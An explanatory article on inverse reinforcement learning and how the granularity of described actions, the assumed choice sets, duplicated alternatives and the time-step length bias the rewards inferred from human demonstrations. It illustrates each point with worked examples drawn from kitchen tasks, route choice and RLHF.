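# How the Level at Which Actions Are Described Changes the Rewards Learned from Them

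## Inferring rewards from behaviour, and three ways to describe the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person is trying to achieve from a record of their behaviour, called a demonstration. A demonstration might be a drive across town or ten minutes of tidying a kitchen. A program uses it to estimate a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, by assuming that the person was trying to make the total of those numbers large. Engineers can then give the estimated function to a robot or a route planner, which uses it to compute its own behaviour.

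The methods are most useful where nobody can write the rule down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as its example, because drivers balance several aims at once and the exact trade-off is hard to state. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes what may be the largest published application, a Google Maps project that estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

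All of these methods need a list of the person's actions, but behaviour isn't already divided into separate actions. Somebody carrying a bowl across a kitchen is contracting muscles, putting the bowl away and saving food for tomorrow at the same time. The level of description is how much behaviour counts as a single action, and the inferred reward can depend on it.

### The forward problem and its reverse

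Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour. Its usual setting, the Markov decision process, has a set of states (the situations that can arise, such as "bowl on the table, fridge shut"), a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the states that may come next. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a good policy is one with a high expected value of

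r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. Opening a fridge door may earn nothing in itself and still have a high Q, because the food can go in next.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers rewards from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) took the states, actions and transition probabilities as known, assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, and asked which reward functions would make it so. Abbeel and Ng narrowed the search to weighted sums of known features, which are measurable properties of a state, such as a car's speed, so that only the weights had to be found.

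People do not always choose the best thing open to them, and many later methods allow for this with the Boltzmann rule. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it as a common form for many kinds of evidence about rewards, from demonstrations to somebody switching a robot off. In slightly simplified notation:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β·V(c)) / Σ exp(β·V(c′))

The alternative the person took is c, and r is a candidate reward function. C is the choice set, the alternatives that the method assumes the person had. V(c) is the average total reward that r gives to the behaviour that follows from c. The sum runs over every alternative c′ in C. The constant β sets how reliably the person picks the better alternatives. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to choosing the best one every time. A person who follows this rule is called Boltzmann-rational.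 Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the rule to one action at a time, with Q in place of V.

Economists reached the same kind of formula in a different way. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the person makes no mistakes, and the choices look random only because the person knows things about the alternatives that the observer does not.

Bayes' rule turns the probability of a choice into a probability for a reward:

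P(r | c) = P(c | r, C) · P(r) / Z

P(r) is the prior, the probability of r before anyone has watched the person, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all candidate rewards add up to one. Suppose β is 1 and there are only two candidates. Under the first, keeping leftovers is worth 2 more than throwing them away, and under the second, both are worth the same. The probability that the person keeps the food is then 0.88 under the first candidate and 0.5 under the second. If the two candidates start out equally probable, seeing the person keep the food one evening raises the probability of the first to 0.64, and seeing it again on a second evening raises it to 0.76.

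*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced maximum-entropy IRL, which seeks a probability distribution over whole paths that matches the average feature counts of the demonstrations without adding any further preference among paths. When each action has only one possible outcome, paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward.

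### One bowl of leftovers at three levels

After dinner, a person scrapes the leftovers into a bowl, carries the bowl to the fridge and shuts the door. *Task 25* in BEHAVIOR, a Stanford collection of household activities for robots, is a similar activity in which half a chicken and half an apple pie go from plates into two containers and then into the fridge. Its listed average duration is 7 minutes 16 seconds.

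At the lowest level, the record consists of motor primitives, which are short movements or control commands such as reach left, close the fingers, lift, tilt and scrape. Each movement differs from the others the person could have made mostly in how they handled the bowl. They took a short path, kept the bowl level and did not jerk it. This description most readily suggests a reward that penalises effort, haste and spilling, and perhaps gives some credit for moving the hand nearer to the bowl. A learner could in principle still discover that the person wanted the food in the fridge, since Q includes rewards through to the end of the task. But it would have to trace that outcome back through hundreds of small movements, using a sufficiently accurate model of how people move.

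A subgoal is an intermediate state that a stretch of behaviour is meant to reach. Described as subgoals, the same minutes contain two entries, food in bowl and bowl in fridge. The description no longer records which hand held the spoon. The natural reward now depends on how objects are arranged, with one number for food being in a container and another for the container being in the fridge. The same reward would fit a person who carries the bowl in both hands and one who slides it along the counter equally well.

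Described as a task-level choice, a decision between whole courses of action, the behaviour is a single choice to keep the food rather than throw it away. This suggests a reward about tomorrow's lunch, or money, or a dislike of waste, set against the bother of clearing up. A robot with only this reward would have a reason to save the food but no guidance on how people like it handled. If it had only the motor-level penalties, it would carry the bowl well but have no basis for deciding whether to keep spoiled rice in it.

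Sometimes the recording equipment determines the level at which actions are described. Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, give the example of an expert driver whose car records the signals to the steering wheel and brake, so the log already consists of states and actions. With a film of two pilots in a cockpit, somebody has to supply a model that turns pictures into actions, even though frames are missing and a nod to the co-pilot may or may not be an action. They also describe a harder case, in which an attacker strikes one pilot, who hits back by reflex. It is unclear whether hitting back is evidence of the pilot's values at all, and if an off-the-shelf action classifier is used, it will be treated as evidence or left out without anyone having considered the question.

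Reinforcement learning has a standard way to treat a longer chunk of behaviour as one action. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced the option, which has three parts:

- the states in which it can start;
- a policy for acting while it runs;
- a rule giving, for each state, the probability that it ends there.

The option "put the bowl in the fridge" can start wherever a filled bowl is within reach. Its policy covers carrying the bowl and opening and shutting the door, and it ends when the bowl is on the shelf and the door is shut. Options can describe behaviour at every level. Sutton and colleagues give examples ranging from muscle twitches and joint torques to picking up an object, going to lunch and travelling to a distant city. An option can therefore be something a person chooses and plans with as a unit.

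*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward for an option as the expected sum of the rewards collected while it runs, each discounted for the time step at which it arrives. Unless discounting keeps track of these time steps, changing the level of description changes the problem. Suppose γ = 0.99 in the BEHAVIOR task, which takes 436 seconds. If each second is a step, a reward at the end is worth little more than 1 per cent of its undiscounted value at the start. If someone redescribes the task as four subgoals and leaves γ unchanged, the same reward is worth 96 per cent, so the person in the kitchen appears far more patient only because the description changed.

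### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even when the level of description is fixed, a demonstration does not determine a single reward. A large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. Ziebart and colleagues point out that this set includes the reward that is zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good. Ramachandran and Amir give a less trivial example, a small world in which the expert's action in one state leads back to that state with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3. A high reward at any one of the three states would account for the expert's policy.

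Potential-based reward shaping is a general way to change a reward without changing the best policy. It uses any function h that gives a number to each state. At every step, it adds γ times the h of the state the person enters to the reward and subtracts the h of the state they leave. Over a long run, these terms cancel except for an amount fixed by the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. Rawat and Rust explain that shaping leaves behaviour unchanged in the original environment but not, in general, in one where actions have different effects. Suppose a learner builds these terms into a rule about states and actions, and gives credit for stepping left because the fridge was on the left. In a kitchen with the fridge on the right, that rule and a plain reward for food in the fridge lead to different behaviour, although no observation in the first kitchen could have distinguished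 them.

This ambiguity is tolerable if the goal is only to repeat the demonstrated task in the same place. Abbeel and Ng proved that their method performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. But anyone who wants to know what the person values, or to use the reward in a different house, has to resolve the ambiguity.

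Every method therefore uses assumptions to choose among the candidate rewards. Ng and Russell preferred rewards that separate the observed policy as widely as possible from other policies. Ramachandran and Amir expressed the preference as a prior, such as one on which most states have negligible reward. They showed that Ng and Russell's method amounts to using a prior of that kind when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. Economists often fix the reward of one action in each state in advance. Rawat and Rust warn that if this guess is wrong, the model can fit behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards. The level of description is another such assumption, and it comes first, because priors and fixed rewards can be applied only once there is a list of actions.

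### Action level, state features and reward frequency

Two other modelling decisions are easy to confuse with the level of description, and an experimenter can vary each of them separately.

One is the choice of state features on which the reward may depend. Ziebart and colleagues studied 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over more than 100,000 miles. They described the drivers' actions as transitions from one road segment to the next, which is far coarser than the steering and braking signals in Steinhardt and Evans's example. The reward depended on 22 counts, such as miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The researchers could have added scenery to the features without changing the actions, or recorded movements of the steering wheel and still let the reward depend only on road type. The choice of features is also separate from the choice of actions in the kitchen example.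 BEHAVIOR defines the end of its leftovers task through conditions such as the half pie being inside a container, and the language it uses for these conditions has no symbols for actions. A robot controlled joint by joint and a robot that chooses among ready-made skills can therefore work towards the same conditions.

The other is how often the reward is given. In the usual formulation of chess, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and it comes only when the game ends, although the players act at every move. An engineer could use shaping to add a reward after each move without changing the best way to play, and the actions would still be single moves. In the kitchen, a reward of 1 when the fridge door closes with the food inside is rare, while a small reward for each centimetre the bowl moves towards the fridge is frequent. Either reward can be used when the actions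 are motor primitives.

One source of the confusion is that an option's reward is the sum of the rewards for everything that happens inside it, so a coarser description of the kitchen scene has fewer, larger rewards. A hundred small rewards for carrying the bowl become one reward for "bowl in fridge". If an experimenter moves from motor primitives to subgoals and also starts rewarding only the finished subgoal, either change could explain a difference in the results.

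## What the person is assumed to have chosen between

A reward learner has to assume what else the person could have done, and the level at which actions are described largely determines those alternatives. If the actions are arm movements, the person putting the bowl away could have reached faster or along a different curve. If the action is keeping the leftovers, they could have thrown the food out. These alternatives, along with the chosen action, make up the choice set C in the Boltzmann rule. Changing C changes the probability of the same behaviour under each candidate reward, and can change which reward fits best.

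Jeon and colleagues define the value V(c) in that rule so that it also covers choices that are not themselves stretches of behaviour:

V(c) = E[r(ξ) | ψ(c)]

Here ξ is a trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, and E is an average. The grounding function ψ turns each alternative into a trajectory or a probability distribution over several. For example, a person standing next to a moving robot can press the off button or leave it alone. A button press has no reward of its own, but ψ can turn "off" into the robot's motion so far followed by standing still, and "leave it" into the motion the robot was about to complete. Pressing the button is then evidence that the person prefers the first trajectory to the second.

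In that case the choice set, C, is short and fairly obvious. For demonstrations, Jeon and colleagues take C to be every trajectory the person could have demonstrated. Nobody shows the person this set, and they warn that a designer who guesses the set wrongly may infer a worse reward.

### One route on the left, three on the right

An example adapted from *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) shows how much can depend on the list of options. An obstacle stands between a person and their goal. One route passes it on the left, and three nearly identical routes pass it on the right. All four are equally good.

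If the choice set contains four routes, the Boltzmann rule gives each a probability of 25 per cent, so the person goes left a quarter of the time. If it contains two directions, ψ turns "right" into an even mixture of the three right-hand routes. This mixture has the same average reward as any one of them, so the rule gives left a probability of 50 per cent.

Now run the inference backwards. Suppose that people in fact split evenly between left and right. A learner that works with directions concludes that the two sides are equally good. A learner that works with routes has to find rewards L and R for which

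exp(L) / (exp(L) + 3·exp(R)) = 1/2

with β set to 1. The solution is L − R = ln 3, or about 1.1. The learner accounts for the "missing" travellers on the right by crediting people with a taste for the left. With ten routes on the right, the imaginary taste would grow to ln 10, about 2.3. Watching more people does not help, because the estimate only settles more firmly on the wrong number.

Both learners fit the even split perfectly, so this map does not reveal the mistake. On a map with one route on each side, however, the route-level learner predicts that 75 per cent of people will go left. A robot that maximises the learned reward would go left even where that way was longer, as long as the extra distance reduced the reward by less than 1.1 units.

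A coarse choice set also requires an assumption about how people fill in the details. If the choice is between directions, the model must specify what "right" stands for when the right-hand routes differ. Suppose one of the three has a reward 3 lower than the other routes. The even mixture is then worth 1 less than the left-hand route, and the predicted share going right drops to 27 per cent. Yet a person who turned right would presumably avoid the worse route. If ψ instead maps "right" to the best right-hand route, the prediction returns to 50 per cent.

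Economists have known a version of this problem since 1960. *Debreu's choice model* recounts how Gérard Debreu raised it that year as an objection to R. Duncan Luce's choice rule, from which the Boltzmann rule descends. Bierlaire's lecture slides, *Nested logit models*, give the usual example. A car and a bus take equally long, so each has a probability of one half. If the analyst then counts red buses and blue buses as separate alternatives, the car's probability falls to one third, although nobody's journey has changed. This happens because, under Luce's rule, the ratio between the probabilities of two alternatives never depends on what else is on the list, a property called independence from irrelevant alternatives. Bobu and colleagues call the result the duplicates problem. Describing actions more finely tends to create a lot of duplicates, since an arm can move towards a fridge in many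 slightly different ways.

### Whole routes, or one junction at a time

A designer might try to avoid the problem by treating a trip as a series of choices at junctions. One trip then counts as more choices, and the prediction depends on where the roads fork and on the value the model assigns to what lies beyond each fork.

Suppose a road forks into left and right, the right-hand road then splits into three, and all four routes are equally good. Ramachandran and Amir's method compares actions by their Q-values, which are equal for left and right at the first fork, so it predicts that half the drivers go left. Maximum-entropy IRL treats the four whole routes as equally likely, so it predicts that only 25 per cent do.

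Ziebart and colleagues argued against the junction-by-junction rule with a similar three-path example, and pointed out that its predictions change for the return trip. If the three right-hand roads reach the destination separately, a driver heading home sees four roads at once, and the rule gives the left-hand one a probability of 25 per cent. The rule compares each path only with others that leave the same junction, a fault known as label bias. As a result, the behaviour with the highest reward may not be the most probable.

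However, choosing in steps is not what separates the two predictions. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, set out the algebra that connects them. Replace the best later value at each junction s with a "soft" value,

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

where the sum runs over the actions available there, and Q is now the immediate reward plus the soft value of the next junction. Let the driver take action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). When these probabilities are multiplied along a route, the soft values in the middle cancel, which leaves

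P(route) = exp(total reward of the route − V(start))

This is the maximum-entropy rule for whole routes. In the example, the three ways onward add ln 3 to the value of turning right, so three quarters of drivers turn right at the first fork. Unlike the ordinary Q, the soft value of a road includes a bonus for the number of ways it can continue. The cancellation works when every action has one certain outcome, there is no discounting, and the trip is sure to end.

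Transport economists use the same model under the name recursive logit. It lets them avoid listing every path, but *Incorporating graph neural network into route choice model* (2025) shows that it still has the independence property, and therefore the duplicates problem. Reward learning research still uses both conventions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models a demonstration as one choice among whole trajectories, while *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) multiplies together the probabilities of the choices at each step, which are based on Q.

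Ziebart and colleagues compared the two approaches on 7,403 taxi trips held out of training. The most likely route under the whole-path model shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 77.3 per cent for the junction-by-junction model. The whole-path model also gave the recorded routes a higher average log probability, −6.85 against −7.91. This is some evidence that the whole-path model predicts taxi drivers better, though the drivers' true rewards were unknown. To save computing time, the researchers trained the whole-path model on a smaller class of "reasonably good" paths instead of every path, which was itself a decision about the choice set.

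### What people did when two more routes appeared

Bobu and colleagues tested the duplicates problem on people. They recruited 80 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded three who failed an attention check. Each participant saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and had to pick a short route that avoided it. The control group saw mirror-image routes on the left and right and, as the attention check, a route through the obstacle. The other group saw the same picture with two more routes on the right, each with the same length and number of turns as the original right-hand route.

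The control group was used to measure any existing preference for one side, and it chose left 47.5 per cent of the time. From that baseline, the Boltzmann rule over routes predicted that 23 per cent of the second group would go left, while the researchers' own model predicted no change. In the second group, 41 per cent went left.

The second group had only 37 people. A rough 95 per cent interval around its result runs from 25 to 57 per cent, which narrowly excludes the Boltzmann prediction but is wide enough that the extra routes may have had some effect. At β = 1, a learner that counts routes would infer from the control group that the right is better by 0.1, but from the second group, which had two extra routes on the right, that the left is better by 0.73.

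The alternative model, LESS, divides each trajectory's weight by the number of similar trajectories around it:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(r(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

The similarity s is highest when two trajectories have the same features and falls off along a bell curve as the features diverge. Three nearly identical routes each get about a third of the weight of a route with no neighbours. A bandwidth parameter, which the researchers fit to a sample of trajectories, sets how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. If the bandwidth is tiny, no trajectory has neighbours, and if it is enormous, they all have equally many. Either way, the correction disappears and the model reduces to the ordinary Boltzmann rule, so it only helps at a bandwidth that separates the groups people distinguish.

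Which model recovers rewards better depends on how people behave. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, inference was more accurate when it used the model that had generated them. The Boltzmann rule learned too little from a demonstration with many close neighbours and too much from an isolated one.

Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a robot arm that was carrying a coffee mug. Nobody can list every path an arm might take, so the learner compared each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives, and the researchers measured how much its conclusions varied from sample to sample. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave steadier results than the Boltzmann rule from a single demonstration with samples of up to 100 alternatives, but there was no difference at 300 and above. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann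 rule was steadier. There was no true reward to check the conclusions against, so the experiment could not show which method was more accurate.

### Grouping the alternatives

The older answer from economics is the nested logit model. The analyst sorts similar alternatives into groups, or nests, and the person chooses a nest and then something inside it. The value of a nest is

λ·ln Σ exp(V/λ)

where V is the value of each alternative inside it and λ lies between 0 and 1. For the map with one route on the left and three on the right, this puts the share going left at 1/(1 + 3^λ). At λ = 1 the answer is 25 per cent, as if all four routes were separate. At λ = 0.5 it is 37 per cent, and it approaches 50 per cent as λ approaches 0. A λ of about 0.24 would reproduce the 41 per cent in Bobu and colleagues' experiment. The attraction is that the analyst can estimate λ from choices, and does not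 have to declare in advance that people think in routes or in directions. But the analyst still has to draw the nests.

*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mai, Chan and Jaillet, 2019) brought the idea into reward learning. In its example, two of three equally good paths share a road and separate only near the end. Maximum-entropy IRL gives each path a probability of one third, however short the separate stretches become. But when those stretches are negligible, one would expect one half for the independent path and one quarter for each of the others. The paper's method learns the reward together with a second function that adjusts how much a variety of onward routes adds to a state's appeal.

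They tried it on 1,832 taxi trajectories, keeping a fifth for testing. The predicted route matched at least 90 per cent of the real one on 67.1 per cent of test trips, up from 63.5 per cent. A small simulated grid is more informative about rewards, because the researchers had set the true reward themselves, at −10 for every square except the goal. The standard method gave a few ordinary squares rewards close to the goal's. The generalised method gave most ordinary squares similar, strongly negative rewards, but got five near the bottom wrong.

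Duplicates also cause trouble when each choice set is explicit and has only two members. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots, annotators compare pairs of answers and an algorithm fits a reward to their preferences. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that adding near-copies of an answer can substantially change the reward the standard algorithm learns. This happens because the algorithm ranks answers by their average win rate against everything in the data.

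Suppose 70 per cent of annotators rank three answers B, A, D from best to worst, and the other 30 per cent rank them A, D, B. If we count each answer's comparison with itself as half a win, B's average win rate is 63 per cent and A's is 60. Now add a near-copy of D. Every annotator prefers A to the copy, so A's average rises to 70 per cent, while B's rises only to 65. The learned reward now puts A first, although no annotator's preferences have changed. This reversal requires annotators who disagree. With a single annotator and enough comparisons, the standard algorithm finds the right rewards.

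Procaccia and colleagues propose a remedy that, like LESS, gives less weight to answers with many near neighbours. They tested it on language-model answers to one prompt, with language models as annotators, and the added copies changed its rewards much less than they changed those of the standard algorithm.

### Options the person never had

When options are duplicated, the learner and the person can agree on which options were available and differ only in how to count them. A learner may also include options that the person never had or never noticed. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't see the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer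 peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors by how the robot's list overlaps with the person's, and by whether the person had access to the best option on either list. They simulated each kind in four 20-by-20 grids. A simulated person travelled from one corner towards a goal in the opposite corner, with penalties for touching lava and for each step. The person picked the best demonstration on their own list. The robot was given the reward for reaching the goal and had to infer the weights on lava and steps. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by planning with the wrong list instead of the right one, so negative regret means the wrong list helped.

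| Class | Robot's list compared with the person's | Who has the best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves some options out | Both | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds extra options | Both | −0.04 |
| A3 | Leaves some out and adds others | Both | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds extra options | Robot's list only | 0.228 |
| B3 | Leaves some out and adds others | Robot's list only | 2.059 |

Each class had 24 runs, and the median regret was zero in every class. Most errors were too small to change what the robot did. The average for B3 is high because a few runs had very high regret, the worst at 24.7.

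In those runs the robot could learn the opposite of what the person preferred. In one example, the person had only two routes to choose from, both long and through lava, and took the slightly less bad one. The robot's list left out the worse route and included several that were shorter and touched less lava. The person therefore appeared to have picked the longest route with the most lava, and the robot inferred that they liked long routes and lava. In class B2 the robot's list still contains whatever the person rejected, which gives it at least some evidence of what they prefer.

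The matching figures for A1 and A2 illustrate a theorem. The expected regret is zero if the person would make the same choice from either list, and if any two lists are equally likely to be assigned to the person and the robot in either order. Swapping the lists reverses the sign of the regret without changing the observed behaviour, so the two cases cancel.

This helps little when the error comes from the level of description. An engineer who records motor commands will always list finer alternatives than a person who thinks in directions, so there won't be equally many opposite errors to cancel these out.

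Freedman and colleagues also based one case on a plausible human habit. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since most people understand a goal as the place where a route should end. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, and it assumed the person could also have chosen a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The person took the best route they had considered, which was long and crossed lava. The robot inferred that they had considered the lava-free route and rejected it, and this one wrongly included alternative was enough to produce a regret of 0.666.

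They advise erring on the side of a long list, which makes the harmless class A2 more likely and B3 less likely. This is sensible for missing options but conflicts with the evidence on duplicates, because an exhaustive list also includes every near-copy. A designer who follows the advice would therefore also need a correction such as LESS or nesting. Transport researchers face the same dilemma. Tran and colleagues note that an analyst cannot observe which paths a traveller considered, and *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) warns that estimates from models of whole paths can still depend on how the analyst chose the candidate paths.

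Later work treats a wrong choice set as one of many ways to misdescribe a person. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness. A robot that treated these people as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies how wrong a model of behaviour can be before the inferred reward stops being accurate.

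*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. The model learns directly which rewards go with which behaviour, so nobody has to specify a choice set. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards from badly flawed demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. However, the method needs a large set of examples whose rewards are already known, and the people the robot meets later must behave like the people in those examples.

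## How many choices a stretch of behaviour contains

A complete list of alternatives does not determine how many times the person chose from it. A camera might take ten pictures while somebody carries the bowl to the fridge instead of leaving it on the counter. The person may have made that choice only once, but a learner that treats each picture as a separate decision counts it ten times.

Suppose a person prefers A to B with log-odds of 1, so the odds of their choosing A are about 2.7 to 1. Under the Boltzmann rule, they choose A with probability 0.73, whereas an indifferent person chooses it with probability 0.50. Seeing A once therefore favours the preference over indifference by 0.73/0.50, or about 1.5 to 1. If the learner treats the same behaviour as ten independent choices, each with log-odds of 1, it multiplies ten such ratios and the evidence rises to about 45 to 1. Starting from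 even odds, it gives the preference a probability of 98 per cent instead of 59 per cent.

Dividing the preference among the steps removes nearly all of this inflation. With log-odds of 0.1 at each step, the probability of A is 0.525, and ten steps in a row give about 1.6 to 1. Shorter steps therefore need smaller rewards. A designer can set a reward per second and multiply it by the step's duration, so that a minute of carrying the bowl earns the same total at one step per second as at thirty steps per second.

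### Shorter steps, smaller differences

The values of actions depend on the step length too. Suppose a person does a for a short time δ and then acts as well as possible. If r is the reward per second, γ the discount per second and V(s) the value of being in state s, then

Q(s, a) ≈ δ·r(s, a) + γ^δ·V(s′)

where s′ is the state δ seconds later. In so short a time the state moves only by about δ·F(s, a), where F is the rate at which a changes it. V(s′) therefore differs from V(s) by about δ·V′(s)·F(s, a), where V′ is the slope of the value. In a comparison with another action b, the terms that don't depend on the action cancel, which leaves

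Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) ≈ δ·[r(s, a) − r(s, b) + V′(s)·(F(s, a) − F(s, b))]

Nothing in the square brackets depends on δ, so halving the step halves the advantage of one action over the other. A person who stands by the counter for one more frame of video loses almost nothing, because they can set off for the fridge in the next frame. The derivation doesn't cover actions whose consequences arrive all at once, such as clicking "buy", which spends the same amount of money whether the step lasts a millisecond or a second.

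Baird (1993), in *Advantage Updating*, designed a learning algorithm around this problem, and Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved the result for environments that change smoothly. Both studied machines that learn to act. Such a machine estimates Q with some error, and it can't rank the actions once the differences between their values are smaller than that error. Baird's algorithm learns these differences separately, and in his simulations it was more than 100,000 times faster than ordinary Q-learning when there was noise or the steps were short.

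In reward inference, the shrinking differences change what the Boltzmann rule predicts. The rule depends only on the advantages, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out, because adding the same amount to every Q in a state doesn't change its predictions. Suppose that walking to the fridge is worth 1 more per second than standing still, and β is 1. The rule then predicts that the person walks 73 per cent of the time with one-second steps, 52.5 per cent with steps of a tenth of a second, and 50.8 per cent with single frames of film at 30 frames per second. With the same reward and the same β, the predicted behaviour goes from fairly purposeful to nearly random as the steps get shorter.

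Raising β as the steps get shorter keeps the probability of each choice at 73 per cent, but it also makes every extra step count as a full additional choice, so the evidence multiplies as it did when one choice became ten. Keeping β fixed leaves the total evidence about right but makes the predicted behaviour wrong. Both settings treat the steps as independent, so neither correctly models a person who decided once.

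A reward fitted at the wrong step length also comes out on the wrong scale. Suppose people choose between A and B once a second, with log-odds of 1 in favour of A, and keep to each choice until the next. If a learner with β fixed at 1 treats every tenth of a second as a choice, A is still chosen at 73 per cent of steps. The learner therefore infers a reward difference of 1 per tenth of a second, or 10 per second instead of 1. Multiplying the whole reward function by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, so a robot that used only this reward would behave the same. The scale matters if an engineer adds another term to the reward. A hand-set penalty for touching hot surfaces, for example, would have a tenth of its intended weight.

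The distortion is worse when commitments differ in length. If a person spends two seconds choosing a container and twenty seconds carrying it, a learner that counts frames gives the carrying ten times as much weight as the choosing, even if the person made only one decision in each.

As in the leftovers task, the discount has to match the step length, so a discount of γ per second becomes γ^δ per step of δ seconds. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024) gives the example of a robot that takes a reading every 30 milliseconds, for which a discount of 0.5 per second is about 0.98 per step. If steps vary in length, each needs its own discount. A learner that applied 0.99 to every frame of a film running at 30 frames per second would give a reward ten seconds away only 5 per cent of its value. It would struggle to explain the walk to the fridge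 by the food at the end, and would tend to assign reward to the walking itself.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows how much a reward fitted to real choices can depend on the assumed discount. The data concern people who have fallen ill and decide whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor. The reward for working without seeing a doctor is fixed at zero. With a discount of 0.90 per step, the estimated reward for staying at home without seeing a doctor is 0.18, and its 95 per cent interval includes zero. With a discount of 0.99, the estimate is 0.86, with an interval from 0.35 to 1.37. An analyst who mistook ten steps for one would confuse discounts roughly this far apart, since 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.90.

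### Deciding once and carrying on

In a hypothetical supermarket, two parallel aisles have ten gaps in the shelves between them where shoppers can change sides. Of 100 shoppers, 73 walk the whole length of aisle A and 27 the whole length of aisle B. Each decided which aisle to walk at the entrance. A step-level learner instead counts 1,000 choices, 730 of them for A. It fits log-odds of about 1 in favour of A at each gap, which add up to 10 for the whole aisle. It therefore puts the odds of walking all of A rather than all of B at about 22,000 to 1, when the actual odds were 2.7 to 1. It also predicts that only 4 shoppers in 100 will stay in aisle A throughout and that nearly all the others will change sides at least once, although none of the 100 shoppers did.

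When the data come from a single shopper who takes ten steps without deviating, the best fit is an infinitely strong preference, or no noise at all. Only the prior keeps the estimated strength of the preference finite.

Overcounting is a smaller mistake when turning back is difficult. A driver ten minutes along a motorway will stay on it under almost any reward, so those minutes provide very little evidence about what the driver wants. A step adds evidence only if the candidate rewards predict different actions next. Overcounting is therefore worst where changing course would have been easy and the person never thought about it.

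One possible remedy is to count only the moments when behaviour changes. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) uses the times at which a person switches actions to infer how they discount the future, with the reward already known. A reward learner could also use these times, which would avoid counting every gap in the supermarket. But it would miss some real decisions, since a driver who considers an exit and drives past it makes no switch.

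Another remedy corrects only the uncertainty. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* calculates its intervals by trajectory, so it does not treat the choices within one person's history as independent evidence. For the shoppers, this would make the intervals about three times as wide but leave the estimate at 1 per gap.

A single interval is also unlikely to suit a whole recording. *Dynamic Decision Frequency with Continuous Options* (Karimi, Jin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of swinging a pendulum upright and then balancing it. The swing takes only an occasional decision, while balancing takes frequent small corrections. Similarly, carrying a bowl across a room takes less frequent decisions than fitting it onto a crowded shelf.

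### Ten road segments ahead

People may also think carefully about the next part of a journey and only roughly about the rest. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, used this idea in receding-horizon inverse planning, the method they applied to the Google Maps routes. The method first finds the best total reward from each junction to the destination. It then works backwards for H rounds using the soft value, which adds a bonus for the variety of ways onward. This models a driver who chooses noisily for the next H steps and takes the best path after that. With H infinite the method becomes maximum-entropy IRL, and with H = 1 it becomes Ramachandran and Amir's rule.

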